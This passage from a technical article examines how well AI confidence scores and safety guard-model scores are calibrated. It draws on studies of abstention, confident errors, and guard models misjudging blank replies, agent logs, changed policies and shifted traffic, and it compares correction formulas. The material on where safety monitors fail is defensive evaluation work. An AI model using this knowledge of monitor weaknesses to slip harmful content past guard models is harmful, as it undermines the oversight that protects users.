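| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
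| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The guesser ranks higher under ordinary grading, shown in the first row. For anyone copying the proposal, the formula is a better source than the preprint's worked examples, which give the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2. With that penalty, answering raises the expected score once confidence exceeds 67%, rather than 75%.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models respond to stated scoring rules, corrects the penalty to 3 and also words the rule a second way. In the second wording, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing. These are the original scores with 3 added to each and the results divided by 4, so the rule is the same. A model that followed it would answer the same questions under both wordings.

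Models don't reliably follow instructions to abstain when their confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, telling them to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above it. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. The wording they chose for the main experiment presented abstaining as asking a better-informed model for help.

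A model that abstains often is not necessarily following the rule, because it might be declining half the questions at random. The operator has to check which questions it declines and whether the answers it gives are right at least as often as the target requires.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that one model could be best at every confidence target if the prompt states the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites earlier work that suggests otherwise. One group trained a model on targets from the full range but failed to get a consistent strategy. Another group argues that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk at once.

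The arithmetic about guessing is beyond dispute. The claim that chatbots still guess confidently because of benchmarks is more speculative. It depends on how much developers optimize for benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues present a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, so they know unusually well how developers train models, and they may have some interest in blaming the benchmarks.

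An operator can test whether a model guesses when it should abstain by asking it the same questions twice, first telling it to give its best guess and then telling it to answer only if it is at least 90% confident. If it answers nearly as many questions the second time, and many of those answers are wrong, it is guessing regardless of the stakes.

### Errors that come with high confidence

Pretraining calibrates a model to its training text, which can be wrong. If 80% of the passages that answer a question repeat a myth, the model minimizes next-token loss by giving the myth a probability of about 0.8. Preference training may then push that probability towards 1. Agreement among samples and P(True) are therefore both likely to be high for the myth.

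Tian and colleagues' results on misconceptions fit this account. For GPT-4, the ECE of agreement among samples was 0.078 on trivia and 0.445 on misconceptions. P(True) did no better for ChatGPT, with an ECE of 0.470. Temperature scaling of the sampled scores lowered GPT-4's ECE on misconceptions only to 0.334. The misconception questions come from TruthfulQA, which selects questions that people often get wrong, so these figures are little evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary traffic. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes some well-known misconceptions. Those that remain may be more obscure, and an operator is less likely to think of testing for them.

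A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases. To exclude false beliefs, they kept only trivia questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions after a different opening, such as a message in the voice of a child with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong.

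The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. A later study, *HACK* (2025), found a range of 9% to 43% across its own models, prompts and measures.

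These percentages are shares of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, not of all errors. One of Simhi and colleagues' two openings introduces Bob, a student who only needs to pass a hard test and does better to guess than to leave a blank, and then has the model answer as Bob. A wrong answer could therefore be a faithful continuation of the story. The childlike opening doesn't have this problem, and it also produced confident errors.

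Random noise is unlikely to explain the confident errors, because the same questions tended to produce them under both openings. For Mistral 7B on trivia, 28% of the questions with a confident error under either opening had one under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors. Chat training made the errors more confident. With the childlike opening, about 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Raising the threshold would catch more of these errors but would also withhold many correct answers.

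Sampling several answers to each of several wordings of a question helps to tell these causes apart. Different wrong answers to one wording suggest that the model is guessing, while the same wrong answer to every wording suggests a false belief or a missing skill. Simhi and colleagues describe a third pattern, in which the model is confidently wrong under one wording but right under the others. Only guessing shows up reliably in a confidence score. Comparing answers across wordings reveals the wording-dependent error, and detecting a false belief requires an outside source.

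### Wording that moves the score

Some of a model's confidence may come from the phrases in its reasoning. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) had nine open models reason through 21,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers added "So, the answer is" to the end of each chain of reasoning and used the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence. They then fitted one regression to predict this confidence from the phrases in the reasoning, and another to predict whether the answer was right.

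In one model, phrases built around "hmm" and "wait" were associated with higher confidence, even though people use those words when they hesitate. "Perhaps" and "mistake" tended to be associated with lower confidence. Most of the phrases had no measurable link to accuracy. The same phrase could also have opposite effects in different models, so operators cannot rely on one list of words for all models.

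A regression of this kind cannot separate wording from subject. Among the phrases that went with low confidence were "subtract" and "km upstream", which probably just mark arithmetic problems. To test for a causal effect, the researchers ran the models again with an instruction to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and once more with an instruction to use them. If the phrases cause overconfidence, the first instruction should lower ECE and the second should raise it. Five of the nine models show how mixed the results were:

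| Model | ECE: normal | ECE: avoid | ECE: use | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: avoid | Accuracy: use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% | 49.6% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% | 24.5% |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62.0% | 25.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 38.2% | 28.2% | 24.0% |

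Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in seven of the nine models, but using them also lowered it in five. For R1 Qwen3 and Phi-4 mini, the opposite instructions had almost the same effect on ECE, which suggests that any extra instruction might have had that effect. R1 Llama's large improvement came with a fall in accuracy to about the level of guessing. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases have a causal effect and that suppressing them improves calibration without loss of accuracy. Their table supports this for a few models, such as Nemotron, but contradicts it for others. It is safer to conclude that some wording correlates with high confidence and gives the operator little information about whether the answer is right.

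An operator can test whether writing style affects a factuality filter by rewording the reasoning, keeping the steps and the answer the same, and scoring it again. If the score crosses the threshold, the filter's decision depends on style.

Harm filters also rely on misleading cues of their own. In the simplest example, Liu and colleagues' guard models confidently flagged the single word "unsafe". A guard model can also rely on the user's prompt when it should be judging the reply. One that reasons before its verdict can give scores that are nearly all close to 0 or 1. The rewriting test works for these filters too, using a harmless text with alarming vocabulary and a harmful one that avoids it.

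## Testing a safety classifier on unfamiliar inputs

A guard model that treats alarming words as a sign of harm can do well on a test set where such words mostly appear in harmful text, and its scores may even be calibrated there. On a medical chatbot, patients mention wounds and overdoses for good reasons, so messages with these words get the same scores but are harmful much less often. The original test doesn't reveal this problem, so the operator has to test the guard model on inputs unlike the ones it already handles well.

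### Why calibration does not carry over

A score can be calibrated overall but wrong for one kind of text, as with Model A's answers about drug doses, so a change in the mix of texts can make it miscalibrated. Suppose a guard model gives 1,000 test messages a 0.9 probability of being harmful. Of these, 800 are open threats, all harmful, and 200 are violent scenes from fiction, half of them harmful under the policy. The score is calibrated on this test because 900 of the 1,000 messages are harmful. On a site for novelists, 1,000 messages with the same score might include 200 threats and 800 violent scenes, in which case only 600, or 60%, would be harmful.

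*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives a condition under which a model's confidence scores stay calibrated when the inputs change. At each level of confidence, the model must on average be as likely to be right about the new inputs as it was about the old ones. The new inputs can differ from the old ones in any other way. An operator needs labeled examples of the new inputs to confirm that the condition holds.

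A change in the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful, can make a classifier's confidence scores more misleading than a change in the mix of topics can. In many test sets, about half the messages are harmful. If 90% of the messages that score 0.9 in such a test are harmful, then harmful messages are nine times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. If only 1% of live traffic is harmful, harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The odds that a message scoring 0.9 is harmful are then 9 to 99, so only one in twelve messages with that score is harmful.

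A policy change alters the correct labels but not the texts or their scores, so comparing new traffic with old can't reveal the problem. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that answer only when they are confident enough, compared this kind of change with a change in base rate. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, its precision fell to 0.753. Adjusting for the new proportions restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the link between inputs and correct outcomes changed but the inputs did not, only fresh labels helped. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with them roughly halved the share of requests the system could answer, and at 10% the recalibrated system answered none. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes.

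### Varying one thing at a time

Testing a classifier on a random part of the data does not show how it handles unfamiliar inputs, because the training data comes from the same sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured the effect on classifiers for malicious prompts. On average, performance looked 8.4 percentage points better with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the sources, than when the researchers held out each dataset entirely. This average understates the problem because it includes harmless datasets on which the classifier was nearly perfect either way.

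Holding out whole datasets shows that something has changed, but not what. To find out, the operator can vary one property at a time:

| What to vary | What to keep the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Format and policy | Replies from a chatbot that the guard model's developers did not use |
| Format | The case and its correct label | One harmful request as a single message, as a long conversation, and as a log of an AI agent's actions |
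| Policy | The text | One message, judged with and without the rule it breaks |
| Intent of the user | Topic and vocabulary | A question about killing mosquitoes and one about killing a neighbour |

For each variation, the operator should measure the expected calibration error (ECE) and the confident-error rate, Lek and colleagues' measure of the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. It also helps to measure the share of confident verdicts that are wrong. Suppose a guard model is over 90% confident about 900 of 1,000 messages and misjudges 45 of those 900. Its confident-error rate is 4.5%, and 5% of its confident verdicts are wrong. A second model is over 90% confident about only 100 of the same messages and misjudges 40 of them. Its confident-error rate is slightly lower, at 4%, but 40% of its confident verdicts are wrong, so its high scores are nearly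 useless.

Testing each variation takes a few hundred labeled examples. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave about 200 items from each of seven test sets to general-purpose language models and to guard models. About 100 items per set were enough to rank the models by F1, and about 150 to rank them by ECE. Measuring rare errors takes far more examples, because a guard model that makes no confident errors on 200 messages could still have a true rate of such errors as high as 1.5%.

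Each test set needs both harmful and harmless text. A perfectly calibrated guard model might give a 0.8 probability of harm to 100 messages, 80 of which are harmful. If the test contains only those 80, the model is right every time at a confidence of 0.8, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 20%. If it contains only the 20 harmless messages, the model is always wrong at the same confidence, so its ECE is 80%.

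Hu reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, and describes it as almost perfectly calibrated on the harmful items. But the model also flagged 85% of the harmless items, so its confident judgments on harmful items were right mainly because it flagged nearly everything. Splitting ECE by class helps show which error a model makes more often, but it is a poor way to judge calibration.

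### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published tests of nine guard models on twelve datasets of prompts and replies. The lowest average ECEs were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, for MD-Judge, which judges only replies. ECE on individual datasets varied much more than the averages. The table covers the six models that judge prompts. Its "mixed" column is calculated from the published figures for the five prompt datasets that contain both safe and unsafe prompts.

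| Guard model | Average ECE, all seven datasets | Average ECE, five mixed datasets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% | 4.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 33.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% | 8.2% | 59.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% | 8.0% | 50.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% | 12.2% | 34.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% | 9.0% | 68.1% |

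The other two datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so models that flag readily and confidently do better on them. WildGuard ranks first only when they are included. On the mixed datasets alone, Aegis-Guard Permissive has the lowest average, and the first Llama Guard is no longer an outlier. All six models are badly calibrated with or without these two datasets.

Liu and colleagues say that guard models tend to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 had a confidence above 90%. The paper's appendix lists MD-Judge and both versions of Aegis-Guard as exceptions, so an operator has to check a guard model's reliability diagram rather than assume its scores are too extreme.

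The researchers also used adversarial prompts, which attackers design to get past safety measures. Across the six models, ECE averaged 51% on these prompts and 20% on the replies to them. (The paper's average for the prompts, 54%, leaves out WildGuard.) WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the prompts, 34.9%, and an F1 score of 92.8%. Its ECE was 19.7% on ordinary prompts from its developers' test set. Liu and colleagues suspect that adversarial prompts differ more from normal text than the replies do. If so, an operator who expects attacks has some reason to give more weight to the reply's score than to the prompt's.

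If the operator replaces the chatbot, the guard model has to classify replies from an unfamiliar source. Across replies from ten chatbots, the ECE of the first Llama Guard ranged from 10.5% (Llama 2) to 49.4% (Solar), and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. The test included only 33 to 69 replies from each chatbot, which is very few for an ECE with 15 bins. With 45 replies and evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated guard model would show an ECE of roughly 12% by chance. The 10.5% is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but the 49.4% is too high to be explained by chance.

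Llama Guard's F1 score on Llama 2's replies was only 44.4%, its lowest for any of the ten chatbots, although Liu and colleagues point out that Meta trained it on replies from its own Llama models, which would make Llama 2's style familiar. Seven of the other eight guard models also had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's replies. A likely reason is that Llama 2 refused most of the requests. A guard model that calls nearly everything "safe" has a low ECE when few replies are harmful and a high one when many are. Replacing the chatbot may therefore change the base rate of harmful replies as well as the style, and the operator should label enough of the new replies to know both.

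### The blank-reply test

A reply filter is supposed to judge the reply. Liu and colleagues checked this by taking the reply away. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, put a single space where the chatbot's reply would be, and had three generations of Llama Guard judge the reply. A blank reply can't harm anyone, so the probability of "safe" should be near 100% after any prompt. The averages were much lower:

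| Guard model | Probability of "safe" after a safe prompt | Probability of "safe" after an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

Only the prompts differed between the two columns, so the score for the reply partly measured the prompt. The gap also grew with each generation. The strangeness of a blank reply as an input doesn't explain the low scores by itself, because Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" a probability of 98.8% when both the prompt and the reply were blank.

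In a deployed filter, this fault would show up when the filter blocks a chatbot's polite refusal of a harmful request. An innocent prompt could plausibly also lower the score of a harmful reply, but the blank-reply test does not measure that.

Lek and colleagues applied the same idea to real text. They took 250 safe replies and paired each one with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies that the model flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 6 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard.

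Real replies make the test more realistic but harder to interpret. "Yes, go ahead" can be safe or harmful depending on the question, so a few of the changed verdicts may have been right. Still, NemoGuard's flags rose by only 0.4 points and ShieldGemma's did not rise at all. Both use separate instructions for judging prompts and judging replies, which seems to prevent the problem. NemoGuard's result is more convincing because NemoGuard also catches harmful replies well. Two of the three ShieldGemma models miss most of them, and a model that flags almost nothing passes this test automatically. Operators running the test should therefore include some harmful replies, to check that the guard model still flags them after an innocent prompt.

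### New formats and new policies

Operators increasingly use guard models to watch AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools. The text to judge is then a log of many steps instead of one message. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested six public guard models on three benchmarks of this newer kind. ATBench contains logs of agents using tools. PolicyGuardBench pairs such logs with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs each interaction with a policy that can change from one example to the next. The table gives the ECE on each:

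| Guard model | Made for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 38.9% | 32.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and replies | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Prompts and replies | 35.0% | 37.6% | 15.4% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent logs | 33.6% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Written policies | 45.0% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
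| DynaGuard 4B | Written policies | 22.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% |

Every model, including the specialised ones, exceeded 30% on at least one benchmark. PolicyGuard had the lowest figure in the table on DynaBench but one of the highest on ATBench. AgentDoG exceeded 30% even on ATBench, the benchmark closest to its purpose, where it had the best F1 score of all the models tested (71.1%).

Some of these figures are weak evidence about confidence. Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an F1 score of 4.3% on PolicyGuardBench, which means that it missed nearly all the violations. An agent can break a company's rules without doing anything that a general guard model classifies as harmful, so the labels may have measured something the model never learned to predict. The benchmarks also differ from ordinary prompt datasets in content and policy as well as format. To build training data, Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000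 labeled cases as conversations and agent logs, keeping the underlying case the same. An operator can rewrite cases from live traffic in the same way to isolate the effect of format.

An unfamiliar format can also send human reviewers more cases than planned. Pham and colleagues took a version of their model without its calibration training and set a threshold so that it would decide at least 80% of familiar cases by itself. At that threshold, it decided only 34% to 42% of the cases on the three benchmarks, so reviewers who had planned for one case in five would have received about three in five.

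*LPG* (2026) tests how guard models respond to a changed policy. The researchers took a text that broke one rule, deleted that rule from the written policy, and ran the model again, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard 8B, which its developers trained to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%. When the researchers withheld the whole policy, all three models flagged almost nothing. DynaGuard's verdicts evidently depended on having a policy, but much less on whether it contained the rule the text broke.

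*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found something similar for guard models that judge images. Several could recognise risky pictures but did not reliably change their verdict when a different policy applied to the same picture. A company that writes its own policy therefore needs test cases where that policy and the usual idea of harm give different verdicts.

### Errors made with high confidence

Lek and colleagues argue that training a guard model to predict a single verdict word makes it more likely to base its verdict on a few telling phrases alone. To show this, they revealed prompts to several guard models a tenth at a time. The probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly 1 when one suspicious phrase appeared. In one example, the phrase was "credit card details", and the models' scores depended on its position in the sentence.

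LLaDA-Guard works the other way round. It hides part of the text it has to judge and estimates how probable the hidden words are, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. By default, it hides 15% of the words and does this three times for each label. The score $s$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

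If the text is 20 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", then $s$ is 3.0 and the probability of harm is 0.95. This formula assumes that half of all text is unsafe. If only 1% of text is unsafe, the same evidence gives a probability of about 17%, so even a model built on this principle needs the right base rate.

Lek and colleagues plotted each guard model's confident-error rate against its expected calibration error (ECE). LLaDA-Guard was low on both measures, while Qwen3Guard, which was the best at ranking harmful text above harmless text, was substantially higher. An operator who chose a guard model by ranking ability alone would have picked Qwen3Guard, which makes many of its mistakes with more than 90% confidence.

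Harmless prompts that look dangerous are a good test for such mistakes. On PHTest, a set of these prompts, LLaDA-Guard was right 87.9% of the time, WildGuard 77.0% and the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 27.9%. Llama Guard 3 did better than all three, at 94.8%, although it is weaker at catching harm in other tests.

The reversed method may not be what makes LLaDA-Guard better calibrated. Lek and colleagues also ran the same trained model in the ordinary way, predicting a verdict word, and its F1 score and ranking were worse. They did not report an ECE for that version, so the good calibration could come from the training data or the underlying model. LLaDA-Guard also had an ECE between 14% and 16% on three of the seven datasets, which is poor by the usual 10% standard.

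### Good calibration on familiar data

Guard models can be much better calibrated on familiar inputs. Pham and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard 0.6B on eight sets of ordinary prompts and replies, the kind of text its developers built it for. Its ECE ranged from 2.1% to 9.3% and averaged 6.5%, compared with 43% on the three benchmarks with new formats and policies. Hu also found the dedicated guard models better calibrated than general-purpose ones, with fewer false alarms, though several missed more harm outside the categories their documentation covers.

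Even on familiar data, a classifier's ECE depends on the set-up used to measure it. Pham and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.5% for Qwen3Guard 0.6B on OpenAI's moderation prompts. Lek and colleagues measured 28.8% for the same model on the same dataset, using the model's "strict" mode. The F1 scores also differ, at 78.8% and 66.1%, so the two teams probably converted the model's output into verdicts differently. An operator who relies on a published ECE but uses different settings may have an actual ECE about six times as high.

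Nor is there one guard model that an operator can trust to be calibrated on whatever comes next. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, a different model out of thirteen had the lowest ECE on each of the seven datasets:

| Dataset | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | ShieldGemma 9B, 2.5% | Granite Guardian 2B, 38.5% |
| OpenAI moderation, prompts | ShieldGemma 27B, 6.1% | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, 28.8% |
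| XSTest, prompts | WildGuard, 3.3% | Granite Guardian 2B, 22.8% |
| PHTest, harmless prompts | ShieldGemma 2B, 6.4% | Granite Guardian 2B, 65.4% |
| SafeRLHF, replies | NemoGuard, 3.8% | ShieldGemma 2B, 35.4% |
| BeaverTails, replies | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, 10.5% | ShieldGemma 2B, 42.4% |
| XSTest, replies | LLaDA-Guard, 1.9% | ShieldGemma 2B, 8.1% |

ShieldGemma 2B performs best on one dataset and worst on three. It rarely flags anything, so it does well on PHTest, where every prompt is harmless, but poorly on datasets with many harmful replies.

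### Traffic that nobody may read

All these tests need labeled examples, but privacy rules sometimes forbid anyone to read the live traffic. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried to work around this at Microsoft. Using only public labeled data, they trained a second model to predict from each input and the guard model's verdict whether that verdict is right. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they held out each of thirteen datasets in turn.

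The guard models did badly on this collection, which includes many attacks. Averaged over the datasets, their verdicts were right 58% to 69% of the time, and they missed 46% to 59% of the inputs they should have flagged. For Granite Guardian, the weakest guard model, the best checker was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples. It judged 84% of the verdicts correctly, compared with 58% for assuming that every verdict is right. For Qwen3Guard the gain was smaller, and the GPT-5.4 checkers did better than that assumption on only six to eight of the thirteen datasets.

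A checker that reads the text can assess harm itself and compare its assessment with the verdict, so much of the gain may come from using a stronger model as a second guard. Faulkner and colleagues also found that the checkers' probabilities could still rank verdicts usefully on new data, even though they were no longer calibrated. An operator can use such a checker to find where a guard model is probably failing, but adding up the checker's probabilities would not give a reliable estimate of how often the guard fails.

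## Correcting the score

If a score ranks well but gives the wrong probabilities, as Model C's does, an operator can correct it with a formula that turns, say, every 0.95 into 0.82. A formula alone can't fix a score that ranks badly, so the developer has to retrain the model or the operator has to add another source of information.

### Formulas that rescale a score

For a guard model with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" depends only on the gap between the two logits, $d = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$, which is also the log-odds of "unsafe". Temperature scaling divides both logits by one positive number $T$:

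$$p_T(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The operator picks the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labeled examples that the model did not see in training. Suppose a guard model has $d = 3$ on 100 messages, so it scores them all 0.95, but only 82 are harmful. Setting $T = 2$ turns 0.95 into 0.82 and lowers the NLL from 0.59 to 0.47. The same $T$ turns every 0.73 into 0.62, whether or not those scores needed correcting.

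With two labels, temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, because dividing $d$ by a positive number keeps its sign. It therefore can't correct for a large change in base rate. In the earlier example, which went from a balanced test to traffic with 1% harm, only one in twelve messages scored 0.9 was harmful. Platt scaling can correct for this change because it replaces $d$ with $ad + b$, fitting both the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$. Here, $a = 1$ and $b = -\ln 99$ change the score from 0.9 to 0.083.

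Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It sorts labeled examples by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of harmful messages falls as the score rises. For example, if 20% of messages scored 0.3 are harmful, but only 15% of an equal number scored 0.4 are, both groups get a corrected score of 0.175. The method can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it also fits random variation when the sample is small.

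The other two corrections in the table need no labeled examples. Contextual calibration runs the guard model on an input without content, such as a single space, and treats the result as the model's bias. It then divides each label's probability on a message by that label's probability on the blank input, and the results can be rescaled to sum to one. Batch calibration divides instead by each label's average probability over a batch of real messages.

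| Correction | New log-odds | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $d/T$ | Labeled examples, preferably from live traffic |
| Platt scaling | $ad + b$ | Labeled examples with the live base rate |
| Isotonic regression | Any function of $d$ that never falls | Many more labeled examples |
| Contextual calibration | $d - d_{\text{blank}}$ | No examples, but access to the guard model's prompt |
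| Batch calibration | $d - \ln(b_{\text{unsafe}}/b_{\text{safe}})$, where $b$ is a label's average probability | Unlabeled messages from live traffic |

### What the formulas did for guard models

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on the guard models they had found to be poorly calibrated. Most of their datasets had no separate validation examples, so they fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming wording, and used that temperature for every dataset. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) over seven sets of prompts.

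| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

Temperature scaling did even less than the table suggests, because the averages include XSTest itself. Without XSTest, scaling lowers Llama Guard's average only from 29.8% to 29.1%. All six averages change by less than one percentage point, and three get worse.

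Temperatures worked better when they were fitted to data similar to the test data. Liu and colleagues fitted new temperatures to 100 labeled examples from the training part of the WildGuardMix dataset and tested them on its test prompts. Llama Guard's ECE on those prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% for the XSTest temperature. On replies, Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 11.1% to 8.6%, whereas the XSTest temperature had raised it to 13.0%. A hundred labeled messages from an operator's own traffic may therefore be more useful for setting the temperature than a larger public dataset.

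Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE for five of the six models but raised WildGuard's by almost ten points. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. Any prompt with a probability of harm above 0.005 is then classified as "unsafe", and a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.91. This produces very low ECEs, 0.2% and 0.1%, on the two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts. But on OpenAI's moderation prompts, most of which are safe, it raises WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

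Those two datasets also account for much of the method's apparent success with the other models. The next table excludes them and shows averages across the five datasets that contain both safe and unsafe prompts.

| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
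| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

On this measure, the correction helped only two models. It harmed all three that gave a blank prompt at least a 90% probability of being safe. A blank prompt is safe, so a guard model that confidently labels it "safe" is right. The method still corrects that confidence, because it treats an even split between the labels as the unbiased response to a blank input.

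Batch calibration raised the average ECE of all six models on prompts, even though each batch was an entire test set. The method pushes the two labels towards being equally common. On traffic that is 1% harmful, a perfectly calibrated guard model gives "unsafe" an average probability of 0.01, and the correction would turn a message's accurate 0.01 into 0.5. Liu and colleagues also suspect that uneven labels caused the increase. On the WildGuardMix prompts, 44% of which are unsafe, batch calibration lowered the ECE of five of the six models.

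For replies, by contrast, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine models, though never by more than 3.3 points. The ninth, MD-Judge, was not overconfident to begin with, and its ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration made seven of the nine worse. On adversarial prompts, the average ECE of the six models that judge prompts fell from 51% to 49% with temperature scaling and to 44% with contextual calibration, but rose to 54% with batch calibration. None of the methods made the scores usable as probabilities under attack, and Liu and colleagues conclude that no single method worked throughout.

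### Why rescaling cannot catch more harm

With two labels, temperature scaling divides every message's log-odds $d$ by a fixed positive number, while contextual calibration and batch calibration each subtract a fixed number from $d$. None of these corrections changes how the messages rank by score.

For every threshold on the corrected score, some threshold on the original score flags exactly the same messages. With temperature $T = 2$, flagging everything above 0.82 after the correction is the same as flagging everything above 0.95 before it. The correction therefore can't improve AUROC or recall at a given false positive rate. The same holds for Platt scaling with a positive slope. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two messages, but it merges some groups of messages under one score, so the operator can no longer set a threshold between them.

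Contextual and batch calibration change a model's verdicts if the threshold stays at 0.5, but moving the threshold on the original score would produce the same verdicts. An operator can easily miss this, because the F1 score may rise as though the model had improved.

Rescaling makes the score a more accurate probability of harm, which matters when the operator sets the threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that letting a harmful message through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking is then the better choice whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1. In the traffic with 1% harm, a message with an original score of 0.9 has a true probability of 0.083 and should pass, but an operator who treated 0.9 as the probability would block it. An operator who instead chooses the threshold by measuring recall and false positives on live traffic gains nothing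 from the correction.

### Correcting each group separately

Applying different corrections to different messages can change their ranking. The earlier guard model gave a score of 0.9 to 800 open threats, all harmful, and to 200 violent scenes from fiction, half of them harmful. Correcting the two groups separately gives the threats a score of 1.0 and the scenes 0.5, so a threshold can now separate them. The new scores also stay calibrated on the novelists' site, with its 200 threats and 800 scenes, where they correctly predict 600 harmful messages. They would no longer be calibrated if the share of harmful scenes changed, for example because the site attracted a different kind of fiction.

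In practice, groups overlap, since one message can be fictional, in Italian and about drugs. Multicalibration handles this by measuring the calibration error in every group, adjusting the scores in the group with the largest error, and repeating until the error in every group is small. It needs enough labeled examples in each group to measure that error.

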